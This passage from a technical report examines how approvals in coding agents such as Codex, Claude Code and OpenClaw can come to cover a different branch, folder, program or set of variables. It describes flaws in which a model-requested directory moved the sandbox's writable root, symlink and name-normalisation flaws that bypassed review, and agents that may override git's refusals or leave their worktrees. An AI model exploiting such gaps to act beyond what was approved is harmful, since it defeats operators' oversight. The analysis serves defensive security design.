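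The new default limits a mistaken push to one branch, but it also makes the push depend more on HEAD. A branch switch between approval and execution changes which branch git pushes under `simple`, whereas it would normally have made no difference under `matching`. I think the change was still right, because a person at a terminal usually knows the current branch better than the state of every other branch, though this is less true of someone who approves commands for several agents at once.

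### A commit approved on one branch and made on another

Suppose Ana has two agent sessions open in `/home/ana/site`. The first is fixing links on the branch `footer`, and the second is about to start on the branch `redesign`. The first agent has edited `footer.html` and staged it, which adds it to the index, git's list of content for the next commit. It proposes `npm test && git commit -m "Fix footer links"`.

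| Time | Session | Event | Current branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | First | Ana checks the branch and approves the command | `footer` |
| 10:01 | First | The tests start | `footer` |
| 10:03 | Second | The agent runs `git switch redesign` | `redesign` |
| 10:05 | First | The tests pass, and the commit runs | `redesign` |

This is context drift in the strict sense. Ana was right about the branch at 10:00, and a prompt showing the branch would have shown the correct one. The fix is now on `redesign`, and `footer` is unchanged. The test result is also unreliable, because git replaced some of the files halfway through the run.

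Unlike `rm`, `git commit` normally prints the name of the branch it has changed, so the first agent could notice the mistake and copy the commit to `footer`. If it doesn't, a bare `git push` could publish the fix on the server's `redesign` branch, along with any unfinished commits there. Running `git push origin footer` instead would send nothing new, which might prompt someone to ask why.

The second session can cause a similar problem even if both agents stay on one branch. The sessions share the index as well as HEAD, and `git commit` records everything in the index, whichever agent staged it. `git commit -a` also includes every edited file that git already tracks. A commit that Ana approved for one file can therefore include the other agent's half-finished work.

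### Which files move, and when git refuses to switch

The switch at 10:03 succeeded because `footer.html` was the same in the latest commits of both branches. Git's rules depend on the state of each file:

| File in the folder | What a switch to `redesign` does |
|---|---|
| Tracked, with no uncommitted edits | Git replaces it with the version on `redesign`, or removes it if `redesign` doesn't have it |
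| Edited, and both branches have the same committed version | The edits stay, staged or not |
| Edited, and the branches have different committed versions | Git refuses to switch |
| Untracked | It stays, but git refuses to switch if `redesign` has a different file with that name |
| Ignored, such as a local settings file | It stays, unless `redesign` has a file with that name, which silently replaces it |

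These rules keep uncommitted edits from being lost, but they don't stop them from ending up on another branch. An older version of Git's manual says that git keeps local edits "so that they can be committed to the" new branch. This helps someone who started work on the wrong branch and wants to move the edits, but in Ana's case it made the mistake possible. If `redesign` had contained a different `footer.html`, git would have refused the switch and the commit would have gone to `footer`.

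`git switch` also refuses to switch branches while another operation, such as a merge, is in progress. An agent can override some of these refusals. The `--discard-changes` option throws away the edits that block the switch, and `--merge` sets conflicting edits aside, switches, and reapplies them on the new branch. After an error message, either option could look sensible, particularly to an agent that didn't make the edits and has no record of another session.

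### What users and vendors report

In the forum thread *Sessions silently switch git branch when another session opens a different branch*, a Cursor user reported opening one session on `main` and a second on another branch, then returning to the first and finding that its branch indicator had changed too. The user had seen this for at least a month. They were using version 3.10.20, which falls between the May and July 2026 builds in the earlier reports about Cursor's Shell tool.

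The user thought Cursor was storing each session's branch incorrectly. Cursor replied that sessions don't have their own branches. All sessions on a folder share one checkout, and each session's indicator shows the branch that checkout is on, even if a subagent switched it. If so, the indicator was accurate, unlike the Shell tool's footer, and the user was remembering an earlier branch.

The explanation fits the steps in the report, though the user was unsure whether the checkout itself had changed every time. The user warned that agents could edit or commit on the wrong branch but didn't identify a commit where this had happened. The thread is good evidence that one session can change another's branch, but weaker evidence of how often this causes harm. The damaged `dev` branch described earlier was an actual loss, but in that case the commands ran in the wrong folder.

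Other vendors document the same sharing. JetBrains' *Parallel sessions and worktrees* says that parallel sessions of its agent Junie share the project's files, and recommends a separate worktree for each task when several sessions change code. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* says that several threads (sessions) can run at once, but advises against letting two modify the same files. That advice isn't enough for local threads in one checkout. Ana's agents could edit different files and still commit to the wrong branch, because both use the same HEAD.

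### Separate worktrees

Ana can avoid the shared HEAD by giving the second session a worktree, or separate checkout, of its own:

`git worktree add ../site-redesign redesign`

Each worktree has its own files, index and HEAD. When the second agent works in `/home/ana/site-redesign`, its branch switches don't affect `/home/ana/site`, and the commit at 10:05 goes to `footer`. The tests also run on one consistent set of files.

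By default, Git won't create a worktree for a branch that another worktree has checked out, and `git switch` and `git checkout` won't switch to one. This partly protects Ana if the second agent mistakenly returns to her main folder. The agent can't switch that folder to `redesign`, because the other worktree is using that branch. It could still switch to a branch that no worktree is using, and options such as `--ignore-other-worktrees` turn this check off.

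Creating a worktree can depend on HEAD. If no `hotfix` branch exists, `git worktree add ../hotfix` creates one from the commit checked out in the folder where the command runs. In UT Austin's slides on parallel work, the command ends with `origin/main`, so the new branch starts there instead. Claude Code also starts new worktrees from the remote's default branch unless the user chooses the local HEAD.

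A separate folder helps only while the agent's commands run there. According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces this for isolated sessions with several checks:

- It blocks its editing tools from changing files in the main checkout.
- It blocks shell commands whose working directory is the main checkout, or whose directory it can't verify.
- It blocks commands that direct git to the main checkout, for example with `git -C` or a variable such as `GIT_DIR`.
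- It blocks commands whose text is too unclear to show where any git command would act.

The checks don't track which files a shell command writes, so `cp` can still change a file in the main checkout if the user's permissions and sandbox allow it. Aident's company blog post *Claude Code Subagents Sharing a Worktree?* refers to reports of subagents that did not stay in their own worktrees. It suggests watching each checkout's branch and status during a trial run, and warns that one clean run doesn't prove the fault is gone.

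### What worktrees still share

Each worktree has its own HEAD, but worktrees share most of the names that git commands use. These include almost everything under `refs/`, such as branches, tags and the local record of the server's branches (`origin/main`, for example).

Suppose Ana reads the latest changes on `origin/main` and approves `npm test && git merge origin/main` in the `footer` worktree. While the tests run, an agent in another worktree runs `git fetch`, which updates `origin/main` for both worktrees. The merge then brings in commits Ana hasn't seen. HEAD was correct throughout, but `origin/main` had moved to a different commit. Using a commit hash instead of `origin/main` would have kept the new commits out of the merge.

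Stashes, which hold edits set aside for later, are also under `refs/`. `git stash pop` applies the newest one by default, so running it in one worktree can apply edits that an agent set aside in another.

Configuration is also shared by default. If one agent changes `push.default`, a bare `git push` can behave differently in every worktree. Git has an extension that gives each worktree its own settings, but older versions of git can't open a repository that uses it. Git's support for submodules (repositories inside another repository) is incomplete, and its manual advises against making several checkouts of a repository that has them. A separate clone avoids the shared names and settings. OpenAI's cloud threads work this way, although the sessions then have to exchange commits through a server.

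An approval given in one worktree can also apply in others. If Ana chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command in a Claude Code worktree, the tool normally saves the rule in the main checkout's settings. The rule then applies in the main checkout and every other worktree of that repository, and it remains after she deletes the worktree where she approved the command.

This is convenient for `npm test` but risky for `git reset --hard`. Ana might reasonably allow the reset in a throwaway worktree that contains nothing she wants to keep. A week later, an agent could run it in her main folder and discard a morning's edits without a prompt, because the standing rule didn't record that she had allowed the command because the worktree's files were isolated.

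### Commands that can name their branch

For a push, Ana can write both ends into the command:

`git push origin refs/heads/footer:refs/heads/footer`

In `git push origin footer:footer`, the source branch comes before the colon and the destination branch after it. Switching HEAD changes neither, so a standing rule that approves this exact command covers only one branch. The shorter `git push origin footer` usually does the same, but a setting for that remote can change the destination.

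`git push origin HEAD:footer` fixes only the destination. After the switch at 10:03, it would have tried to put the commits from `redesign` on the server's `footer` branch. Git would have refused only if that meant dropping commits from the server's branch.

A branch name can also gain new commits between approval and the push. Ana can replace the source with a commit hash to fix exactly what git sends. For a push that replaces published history, she can fix the destination's old state as well:

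`git push --force-with-lease=footer:3f2a1c9 origin footer`

Git carries out this push only if the server's `footer` still refers to commit `3f2a1c9`. This is binding with revalidation, and Ana can read the expected state in the command. If she leaves out the hash, Git compares the server's branch with the local record of it. Any background `git fetch`, including one in another worktree, can update that record, and the push may then overwrite commits that nobody has looked at.

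`git commit` has no equivalent. Its text can name files, so `git commit footer.html` leaves out whatever the other agent has staged, but Git's manual lists no argument for the branch. A dry run can show the branch and the files beforehand, though either may change before the real commit. Without a separate worktree, the command needs a check immediately before it:

`npm test && test "$(git branch --show-current)" = footer && git commit -m "Fix footer links"`

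Because the check comes after the tests, the shell would have found `redesign` at 10:05 and stopped before the commit.

A pre-commit hook, a script that git runs before each commit, can enforce a more general rule, such as refusing all commits to `main`. But the hook has no record of which branch Ana approved unless the harness supplies one, and `--no-verify` skips the hook.

Separate worktrees are the better default for parallel sessions because they also protect the index and the files under test. They make the target easier to name, too. If only one session uses `/home/ana/site-redesign`, `git -C /home/ana/site-redesign commit` shows Ana which checkout the commit will change. That session can still switch its own branch, so the check is still worth adding for a commit that must go to a particular branch.

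## Codex: the working directory in session approvals and sandbox limits

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stores the working directory with each session approval. If a person allows `pnpm test` for the session in one folder, Codex asks again before first running it in another. The directory also affects which files a command can change, because Codex's sandbox normally allows writing only in the current project. Until September 2025, a flaw let the language model change where commands could write by requesting a different folder.

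OpenAI describes the sandbox and the approval policy as separate controls that work together. Codex can run commands without prompting while they stay within the sandbox's limits, and it asks for approval when a command needs to go beyond them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default. A test that downloads sample data therefore needs approval, while one that only reads and writes project files usually doesn't.

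### What Codex stores with a session approval

Mercer, in *Codex Keeps Asking for Approval?*, describes issue 37603, a bug report of 8 August 2026. Someone runs a command, chooses "Allow for this session", changes to another directory and runs the same command again. Codex shows a second prompt. The report puts this down to the approval key, the set of values under which Codex stores an approval and later looks it up. The key has five parts:

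| Part of the key | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Environment | The place where the command runs, such as a laptop or a container |
| Command | The program and its arguments |
| Working directory | The folder where the command starts |
| Terminal mode | Whether the command runs attached to a terminal |
| Permission profile | What the command may read, write or reach |

The issue was still open when Mercer wrote, and Mercer treats its explanation as a strong report that OpenAI had not confirmed. Codex's source code supports the part about the directory. In late 2025, a key already held the command and the directory. *Add unified exec escalation handling and tests (#6492)* then added a third value recording whether the agent asked to run the command outside the sandbox.

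"Environment" in the key almost certainly means a place where the session runs commands, not environment variables. In May 2026, Codex's developers began adding an `environment_id` to the agent's tool calls so that one session could work in several places. According to *Codex CLI Multi-Environment Sessions* (2026), each environment has its own working directory, sandbox settings and permission profile. OpenAI uses the term the same way in its instructions for running Codex on a company's own machines, where the program that executes commands starts with an environment ID. An approval for a command in a test container therefore wouldn't cover the same command on Ana's laptop.

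In the late-2025 code, each request to run a command included environment variables, but the approval key did not. If this is still true, an approval given while `AWS_PROFILE` was `staging` would still apply when it was `production`. This is unlikely within one session, because Codex builds the variables from the `shell_environment_policy` setting, which works a little like sudo's `env_reset`. A sample configuration in *Codex CLI Environment Management* (2026) sets `AWS_PROFILE` to `staging` and drops every variable beginning with `PROD_`.

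The key doesn't include HEAD either. According to *Codex Source Dive (V)*, Codex protects the `.git` folder even inside the workspace, so a commit can need approval. Suppose Ana allows `git commit --amend --no-edit` for the session while `footer` is checked out, and another session then checks out `redesign` in the same folder. All five parts of the key still match, so the next time the agent runs the command, Git replaces the latest commit on `redesign` without Codex prompting Ana.

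### The same `pnpm test` in two folders

pnpm is a package manager for JavaScript, and `pnpm test` runs whatever test script the current package defines. Take Ana's two packages from the Claude Code example. The script in `importer` still empties and refills a database, but the one in `web` now downloads some sample pages for its quick checks. Both need to run outside the sandbox, one to reach the database and the other to reach the internet.

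At the first prompt, Ana can choose "Allow for this session" or "Allow commands starting with…". The second option stores a standing rule for a prefix, here `pnpm test`. The table shows when another prompt would appear.

| Run | Folder | After a session approval | After a prefix rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `web` | Ana approves | Ana approves |
| 2 | `web` | No prompt | No prompt |
| 3 | `importer` | Prompt | No prompt |
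| 4 | `web` | No prompt | No prompt |
| 5, in a new session the next day | `importer` | Prompt | No prompt |

The prompt at run 3 gives Ana a chance to save the database. It requires one extra decision from her, but she doesn't have to approve the command again when she returns to `web` at run 4 because the first approval is still stored.

The number of approval prompts can grow with the size of the project. If c different commands need approval in d folders, Codex can show up to c × d prompts in a session, compared with c if the approval key did not include the directory. In a repository with twelve packages, three commands that need approval in every package could produce 36 prompts instead of three.

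Many of those prompts would be unnecessary. `git fetch` does the same thing in `/home/ana/site` as in its subfolder `web`, but the two directories produce two keys. The same applies to `cd /home/ana/site/web && pnpm test`, which runs the tests in `web` wherever it starts.

File edits don't have this problem. In January 2026, Lin made session approvals work for Codex's editing tool and keyed them by the absolute path of each file. An absolute path identifies the file by itself, so the key doesn't need to include the working directory.

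Mercer suggests two ways to reduce the prompts without weakening the approval. The agent can run repeated commands from one stable directory and name the package in the command, as in `pnpm --dir web test`. When a command has to start somewhere else, the agent should pass the folder through the tool's working-directory parameter instead of putting `cd` in front. In Codex, the parameter becomes part of the approval key, and adding `cd` creates a new command text that no earlier approval matches. Cursor's staff recommended using `cd` because Cursor's Shell tool sometimes did not apply its working-directory parameter.

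### Prefix rules ignore the folder

According to issue 37603, "Allow commands starting with…" keeps working after a directory change. The source code for this option, *whitelist command prefix integration in core and tui (#7033)*, is consistent with that. Codex passes the working directory to the function that asks the user, but when it saves the rule, it passes on the prefix and no directory. Ana's rule would look like this:

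`prefix_rule(pattern=["pnpm", "test"], decision="allow")`

Unlike her session approval, the rule also outlasts the session and matches longer commands that begin with the same words, such as `pnpm test --update`, which in some test tools overwrites the stored results that later tests depend on.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to keep prefixes precise, and recommends `["pnpm", "run", "lint"]` over a pattern such as `["python"]`, which would allow any Python program. A precise prefix limits the command but can still leave the working directory unrestricted. `pnpm run lint` runs whichever script the current package defines as `lint`.

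Ana can write the folder into the prefix instead:

`prefix_rule(pattern=["pnpm", "--dir", "/home/ana/site/web", "test"], decision="allow")`

This rule doesn't match a bare `pnpm test` in `importer`, so Codex would ask before running it there. The rule works only if the agent writes the command in exactly this form, so Ana would have to request that form in the project's instructions. The rule needs the full path because `--dir web` would refer to a different folder if the agent ran the command in another project.

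A stored rule that Ana approved can also stay in effect after the environment variables change. In the sample configurations, a person switches between staging and production by starting Codex with a different profile. That ends the old session and its approvals, but personal rules are in a separate file, so a rule saved while working on staging would presumably still apply to production.

### Bug or safeguard?

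The repeated prompt looks like a bug to the user because the button is labeled "Allow for this session", the session hasn't ended, and the command is the same. In the OpenAI forum thread *VS Code OpenAI Codex keeps asking permission*, a user complained that Codex ignored "Approve This Session" and "just keeps repeating the ask", and that an earlier fix had stopped working. The user didn't mention changing directories, so something else may have caused the prompts. Mercer describes an older issue, 4212, in which native Windows versions repeated prompts because of how Codex translated commands. Lin's change also fixed a button in the VS Code extension that hadn't worked for file edits.

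OpenAI argues that too many prompts harm security. In an illustrative snapshot of its internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions went outside the sandbox and would have interrupted someone in manual approval mode. A reviewing model approved 713 of these and denied seven. If human approvers agreed with the model, they would approve about 99 of every 100 prompts, and a person who has just approved 99 may not read the next one. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, lists the idea that more frequent prompts make the user safer as a common misunderstanding.

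The argument for asking again is that approval for `web` does not imply approval for `importer`. GitLab faced a similar choice with its assistant, Duo, after users asked it to remember their approvals. GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals* proposes remembering an approval for every use of a safe tool, such as a file search, but only for the exact arguments of a dangerous one, such as running a command. Matching exact arguments would not distinguish Ana's two test runs, because both use the same command text.

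Keeping the directory in the key seems right for commands like `pnpm test`, because what they do depends almost entirely on the folder, but the label is weaker. If it read "Allow in `web` for this session", Ana would know what she was agreeing to. A second prompt that read "You allowed this in `web`. Allow it in `importer` too?" would show her that only the folder had changed. With the present label, a person who takes the repeated prompt for a bug may approve it by reflex, or switch to a prefix rule to make it stop. The prefix rule removes the protection in every folder and for later sessions as well.

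Codex could offer an approval for the whole repository as a compromise. This would suit `git fetch`, but it would let `pnpm test` empty the database again.

### Prompts without a command

A person can notice a changed directory only if the approval prompt shows it. For a time, some approval prompts in Codex's VS Code extension and app didn't even show the command.

Rao (2026) reproduced the problem with a rule that required approval for `echo`. When the agent tried to run `echo`, the approval prompt was blank. Codex's message to the extension contained identifiers and a reason, but no separate field for the command or the directory. The extension relied on a suggested rule change to fill the prompt. In this case there was none, so the approver saw neither the command nor the directory it would run in.

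On 21 January 2026, Rao added the command, the working directory and a breakdown of the command's actions to the newer approval message that Codex sends to the editor and app. The internal approval request already included the command and directory in an earlier version of the code, Docs.rs' *codex-protocol 0.63.0*. Rao said the change was meant to let the editor and app display the correct command. Whether a person also sees the directory depends on how each program lays out its prompt.

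The directory in the request should be the right one, because the late-2025 Codex code uses the same request to set the directory for the approval key, the prompt and the new process. An earlier `cd` in another process can't change that path while Codex waits for approval, although someone could still replace the folder it leads to. In Cursor, by contrast, the path in the footer could differ from the running process's folder.

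### A sandbox limit that the model could move

Codex also uses the working directory to set the writable root, the folder inside which the sandbox lets commands change files. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could use a directory generated by the model as the writable root, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10. The flaw did not affect the block on network access.

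The directory the agent requested was meant to set only where the command started. Because of the flaw, it could also set where the command was allowed to write. For example, if Ana starts Codex in `/home/ana/site` and the agent mistakenly asks to run `rm -rf build` in `/home/ana/firmware`, the command could delete the release scripts she keeps in that `build` directory.

| | Up to 0.38.0 | From 0.39.0 |
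|---|---|---|
| Where the command starts | `/home/ana/firmware` | `/home/ana/firmware` |
| Where the sandbox allows writing | Could be `/home/ana/firmware` | `/home/ana/site` |
| Result inside the sandbox | The release scripts could be lost | The sandbox blocks the deletion |

The flaw could also weaken the approval. Codex asks for approval mainly when a command needs to leave the sandbox, and a command never needs to leave if the sandbox moves with it. Codex also has rules for risky commands, so it might still have asked about `rm -rf`, but a script that overwrote files in `firmware` could have run without Ana seeing the command or the folder.

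OpenAI released the fix in version 0.39.0, and users of the editor extension needed version 0.4.12. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) dates the advisory to 19 September. Codex now bases the limit on the folder where the user started the session. It also converts the path to a standard full form before checking it, so a symbolic link or a `..` can't disguise its location. Cursor's later flaw, in which the `working_directory` argument could widen the sandbox's writable area, had the same basic cause.

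The sandbox limit keeps a mistaken command out of `firmware`, but it treats `web` and `importer` the same because both are inside `site`. The approval key distinguishes them, but only for commands that need approval.

### Which folder the session started in

After the repair, Codex's record of the starting folder matters more, and in spring 2026 that record could be wrong. Codex can run sessions through an app-server, a background process that its interfaces connect to. If an app-server was already running on the machine, typing `codex` in one project could open a session in the folder where the app-server had started.

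*Fix* (canvrno-oai, 2026) describes how Codex treated the connection to a local app-server as a request for a remote workspace, and then dropped the user's current directory unless the command included `--cd`. After the repair, merged on 19 May, a plain `codex` command keeps the directory where the user typed it, while `codex --remote` behaves as before. An automated check during the review found that a running app-server could also miss settings given on the command line, so the developer made Codex start without that server when those settings would be lost.

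Binding approvals to the context would not have helped, because the context was wrong from the start. If Ana had launched Codex in `site` and the session had started in `firmware`, the sandbox would presumably have protected the wrong project, and every session approval would have matched in the wrong directory. Codex could have caught the mistake by comparing the session's directory with the terminal's.

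A user who resumes an old session from a new folder could mean to use either directory, so since January 2026 Codex has prompted them to choose. According to *Ask for cwd choice when resuming session from different cwd (#9731)*, it offers the last directory the session used, or the session's original directory if the last one no longer exists.

The user can now also move the limit on purpose. *Working Directory Commands in Codex CLI v0.149.0* (2026) describes the `/cd` command, which Codex gained on 20 August 2026. When Ana types `/cd /home/ana/firmware`, the writable root moves to `firmware`, and `site` becomes read-only unless she has listed it separately. This doesn't bring back the old flaw, because the user types the command and Codex first checks the new path against the session's permissions.

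Environment variables don't change, so Ana could move to a project that needs a different Python environment and still have the old one active. Her session approvals from `site` would no longer match, so Codex would ask for approval again. Her prefix rules, including the one for `pnpm test`, would still apply. `/pwd` prints the session's directory, which can differ from the directory of the terminal Codex is running in.

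## OpenClaw: an approval record that came to include the context

In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on several of its owner's machines, checked that a command's working directory matched the approved one. But it compared the paths as text, and the same path could point to a different folder by the time the command ran. Between February and April 2026, OpenClaw's developers fixed five flaws that let an approved command run in an unapproved context. Afterwards, an approval covered the exact arguments, the directory's real path, the variables requested for the command and the full path of the program.

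### A gateway that approves and a node that runs

OpenClaw splits the work between two programs, often on different machines. The gateway is the central process, which handles approvals. A node is a program on another machine, such as Ana's laptop, that runs commands for the gateway. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes the process as it stood in June 2026:

1. OpenClaw prepares a plan of the run, which contains the arguments, the directory, the agent and the session.
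2. The gateway stores the plan under an approval ID and sends out a prompt.
3. Ana allows or denies the command.
4. The gateway forwards the approved run to the node, using the stored plan.

OpenClaw had no such plan before version 2026.2.26. The gateway stored the directory as written in the request, and the node looked up the path after the approval. The gateway can't look up a folder on Ana's laptop itself, so the fix had to involve the node before the prompt as well as after it.

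Ana may also be away from both machines. OpenClaw can send approval prompts to chat services such as Slack and Telegram, where she replies with `/approve` and the ID. On a phone, she has no terminal window where she might notice that the directory is wrong.

By November, OpenClaw's default settings let commands run on the gateway and on nodes without asking the user, so many users never see these prompts. The repairs matter to people who have turned approvals on.

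### The same path, a different folder

Suppose `/home/ana/current` is a symbolic link to whichever project Ana is working on, currently `/home/ana/site`. The agent proposes running `rm -rf build` in `/home/ana/current`. After the prompt appears on Ana's phone but before she approves it, a script on the laptop changes the link to point to `/home/ana/firmware`.

In version 2026.2.24, this approval still matched because of a flaw tracked as CVE-2026-32043. According to GitHub's *GHSA-MWCG-WFQ3-4GJC* (2026), the gateway compared the directory as text, but the node resolved the path when it ran the command. The text was still `/home/ana/current`, so the command would have deleted the release scripts in `firmware`.

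Version 2026.2.25 rejected a working directory that was itself a symbolic link. It also converted program names containing a path to their real paths before starting the programs. But the directory check missed links earlier in the path. If the agent had asked for `/home/ana/current/web`, the path would have passed because `web` was an ordinary folder, even though the link `current` could still be repointed. GitHub's *GHSA-F7WW-2725-QVW2* (2026) describes this flaw, CVE-2026-27545.

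Checking only the last component of the path was not enough, as Bishop and Dilger's formula implies. Version 2026.2.26 checks every component and rejects any path that passes through a changeable link.

The same version introduced the stored plan, which holds the directory's canonical path, the full path after the system has followed any links. In one test in OpenClaw's source code change *refactor!: remove versioned system-run approval contract*, a request names `/tmp/link/sub` but its plan holds `/real/cwd`, and the approval prompt receives `/real/cwd`. The approver can then judge the folder itself without having to remember where a link leads.

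That code also ignored later changes to the request. If the agent's final request named another directory, the gateway replaced it with the one in the plan, much as sudo overwrites a user's variables. This protected Ana, but it could confuse the agent, which might mistake output from `site` for output from `firmware`. By June, OpenClaw's documentation said that the gateway rejects the run if the caller changes the command, directory, agent or session after requesting approval. Rejecting the run is better here because it reveals the mismatch.

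### Binding the requested variables

Version 2026.2.26 also repaired CVE-2026-32058. According to GitHub's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026), someone could reuse an approved request with different environment variables, because approvals did not always include them. The repair added a binding with five parts:

B = (arguments, directory, agent, session, h(environment))

Here h is a hash, a short value computed from the variables' names and values. If one value changes, the hash almost certainly changes, so the gateway can compare two sets of variables without storing the values in the binding. OpenClaw builds B when it requests approval and again when the run arrives, and it refuses the run if any part differs.

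The binding carried a version number. The repair removed an older comparison that accepted records without one and could therefore have let through a record that lacked the environment hash. Soon afterwards, the developers dropped the version number and made the plan compulsory. Since then, the gateway has rejected any node approval request without a plan.

The hash covers only the variables that the agent requests for this command, not those the node inherited when it started. If Ana restarts the node from a terminal where `AWS_PROFILE` is `production`, a pending approval would presumably still match, even though `aws` commands would now reach another account.

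Prompts also show less than the binding covers. For commands on the gateway, OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): surface env override keys in exec approvals* added the names of requested variables to the prompt, but not their values. If the agent requests `AWS_PROFILE=production`, Ana sees that it is setting `AWS_PROFILE` but not which account it chose. On a node, the binding would stop the value from changing after she approves the command, but she would still have approved it without seeing the value.

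### The program behind a short name

The February repairs pinned the path of a program such as `./reset-db`, but not of one named without a path, such as `tr`. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31997* (2026) explains that if the result of the PATH search changed after approval, OpenClaw could run a different program. OSV's *CVE-2026-31997* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists 2026.3.1 as the repaired version.

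OpenClaw now replaced the short name with the program's real path, such as `/usr/bin/tr`, and stored that path in the plan. It did the same for allowlisted commands. A program added to an earlier PATH directory while the prompt was open could no longer run in place of `tr`.

Rewriting a command in this way can change what it does. In a Python virtual environment, `.venv/bin/python` is often a link to the system's interpreter, and Python uses the path it was started from to find the project's packages. If OpenClaw replaced the link with the real path, the program would presumably start without those packages. According to a later changelog entry, OpenClaw's developers fixed a related fault by changing the path checks so that an approved wrapper command such as `env sh -c …` could not turn into a different command.

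When the agent submits a line of shell text, the node starts a shell to run it. For `rm -rf build`, the argument list is `/bin/sh`, `-lc` and the whole line. Pinning the path of `/bin/sh` doesn't pin the path of `rm`, which the shell looks up when it runs the line. The `l` in `-lc` makes the shell a login shell, so before running the line it reads start-up files that may change `PATH`.

By November, OpenClaw had closed part of this gap. The November edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* says that the gateway identifies the program in every part of a compound command before anyone reviews it, and checks again before launch. It refuses the command if a new program appears earlier in PATH. If the program file is writable, OpenClaw also compares a hash of its contents. Nodes have a similar check, but it doesn't cover programs inside a shell line while a remote person decides whether to approve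 it.

### One record, a match and a refusal

Take the script `reset-db` from the Claude Code example, which resets the database named in `DB`, or the main one if `DB` is unset. The agent asks to run it on Ana's laptop with two variables, `DB=scratch` and `LANG=C`. It submits a program with arguments, not a line of shell text. Ana approves, and one of two requests then arrives:

| Part of the binding | Stored for the approval | Request A | Request B |
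|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | `/home/ana/site/reset-db` | The same | The same |
| Directory | `/home/ana/site` | The same | The same |
| Agent | `main` | The same | The same |
| Session | `agent:main:main` | The same | The same |
| Environment hash | h(`DB=scratch`, `LANG=C`) | h(`LANG=C`, `DB=scratch`) | h(`DB=main`, `LANG=C`) |
| Result | | OpenClaw runs the script | OpenClaw refuses |

Request A lists the variables in another order, but OpenClaw's comparison ignores the order, so the hashes are equal. Request B has a different value for `DB`, so the gateway returns the error `APPROVAL_ENV_MISMATCH`. A request without `DB` would also fail to match, which matters because the script resets the main database when `DB` is missing.

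OpenClaw compares the arguments as a list because different lists can look the same on screen. Given the arguments `-rf`, `build` and `old`, `rm` deletes two folders, but given `-rf` and `build old`, it deletes one folder with a space in its name. If a prompt joins the arguments with spaces and adds no quotation marks, Ana sees `rm -rf build old` in both cases, but the binding for one doesn't match the other.

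According to OpenClaw, requests that go through a shell keep only a few requested variables, such as `TERM` and `LANG`, much like sudo's list of permitted variables. The agent would therefore have to write `DB=scratch ./reset-db` in the command itself, where Ana can read the value of `DB`. For runs that don't go through a shell, the February repair also added to a list of forbidden variables `GIT_EXTERNAL_DIFF`, which sets the program git uses to display differences.

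### Variable names treated in two ways

The binding failed for some variables until version 2026.4.2. According to GitHub's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* (2026), OpenClaw normalised variable names differently for approval and execution. It could leave a name that is valid on Windows but not portable out of the approval binding and still pass the variable to the command. The standard Windows variable `ProgramFiles(x86)` has such a name, because portable names don't contain parentheses.

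Write e₀ for the variables requested at approval and e₁ for those in the final request. Let a(e) be the variables that OpenClaw kept for the approval, and s(e) those it passed to the new process. OpenClaw checked whether

h(a(e₀)) = h(a(e₁)),

but it ran the command with s(e₁). If the two requests differed only in a variable that a dropped and s kept, the hashes were equal and the command still ran with a different environment. In this situation, the hash could work perfectly and offer no protection.

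The flaw did not require anything to change after approval. Even if the variable was in the original request, Ana's prompt could omit it because OpenClaw had already dropped its name. NVD's *CVE-2026-34426* (2026) indicates this by describing the flaw as bypassing the operator's review. OSV's *CVE-2026-34426* (2026) links that record to GitHub's advisory.

The repair made the approval use the execution's rules for names, so that a(e) = s(e). The directory flaws had a similar cause, since the gateway compared paths as text while the node followed their links. It is safer to work out each value once and use the result for the prompt, the comparison and the new process. If two parts of the software interpret the same input separately, a later change to either can bring the problem back.

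### Checking the folder just before the run

A path without links can still come to refer to another folder if somebody renames the old one and puts a new one in its place. OpenClaw's developers therefore added a check on the folder's identity, which the file system records separately from its name. In *fix: revalidate approval cwd before system.run execution*, the node does the following:

1. It receives the approved run, finds the directory's real path and rejects any changeable link.
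2. It records the identity of the folder at that path.
3. It finishes its other policy checks.
4. Immediately before starting or forwarding the command, it checks the path and the identity again.

If the identity differs, the node blocks the command and reports that the directory changed before execution. This is revalidation in the sense used earlier, but the node first records the identity after Ana approves the command, not when the prompt appears.

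Suppose a deployment script replaces Ana's whole `site` folder while a prompt for `rm -rf build` is waiting:

| Time | Event | Folder at `/home/ana/site` |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | OpenClaw stores the plan, and the prompt appears | The old one |
| 14:05 | The script renames the folder and creates a new one | The new one |
| 14:10 | Ana approves, and the node records the folder's identity | The new one |
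| A moment later | The node checks the identity again and runs the command | The new one |

Every check passes. The path is the same as in the plan, it contains no links, and the folder hasn't changed since 14:10. To catch the replacement at 14:05, OpenClaw would have to record the folder's identity at 14:00 and store it in the plan. The plan had no field for it at the time of this repair. Ana would then have to approve the command again after each deployment, but that seems reasonable for a command that deletes files.

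A much shorter interval remains after the last check. The node gives the operating system the directory's path, and the system looks it up again when it starts the process. On a Mac, the node may first forward the run to OpenClaw's companion app, which makes the interval somewhat longer. Starting the process from a folder that the node has already opened, as described earlier for file descriptors, would eliminate this interval. For accidental changes, it matters less than the wait for Ana's answer, because a deployment is far more likely to happen during ten minutes than during a few milliseconds.

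OpenClaw has closed the interval for its own approval rules. By November, its Mac app checked a command against the current rules inside a locked database transaction, so nobody could edit the rules during the check. The check requires only that the rules still allow the command, so an unrelated edit doesn't cause a refusal. OpenClaw can do this because it controls the database, but it can't lock Ana's folders or cloud settings the same way.

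### How long an approval lasts

A pending approval expires after 30 minutes by default. If nobody answers in time, OpenClaw denies the command unless the owner has chosen another fallback. During the wait, a change to the directory path or a requested variable causes a refusal, but anything outside the binding can change undetected. A shorter limit leaves less time for such changes, though it would be inconvenient for someone who approves from a phone. In early March, one way of requesting a node command allowed only two minutes.

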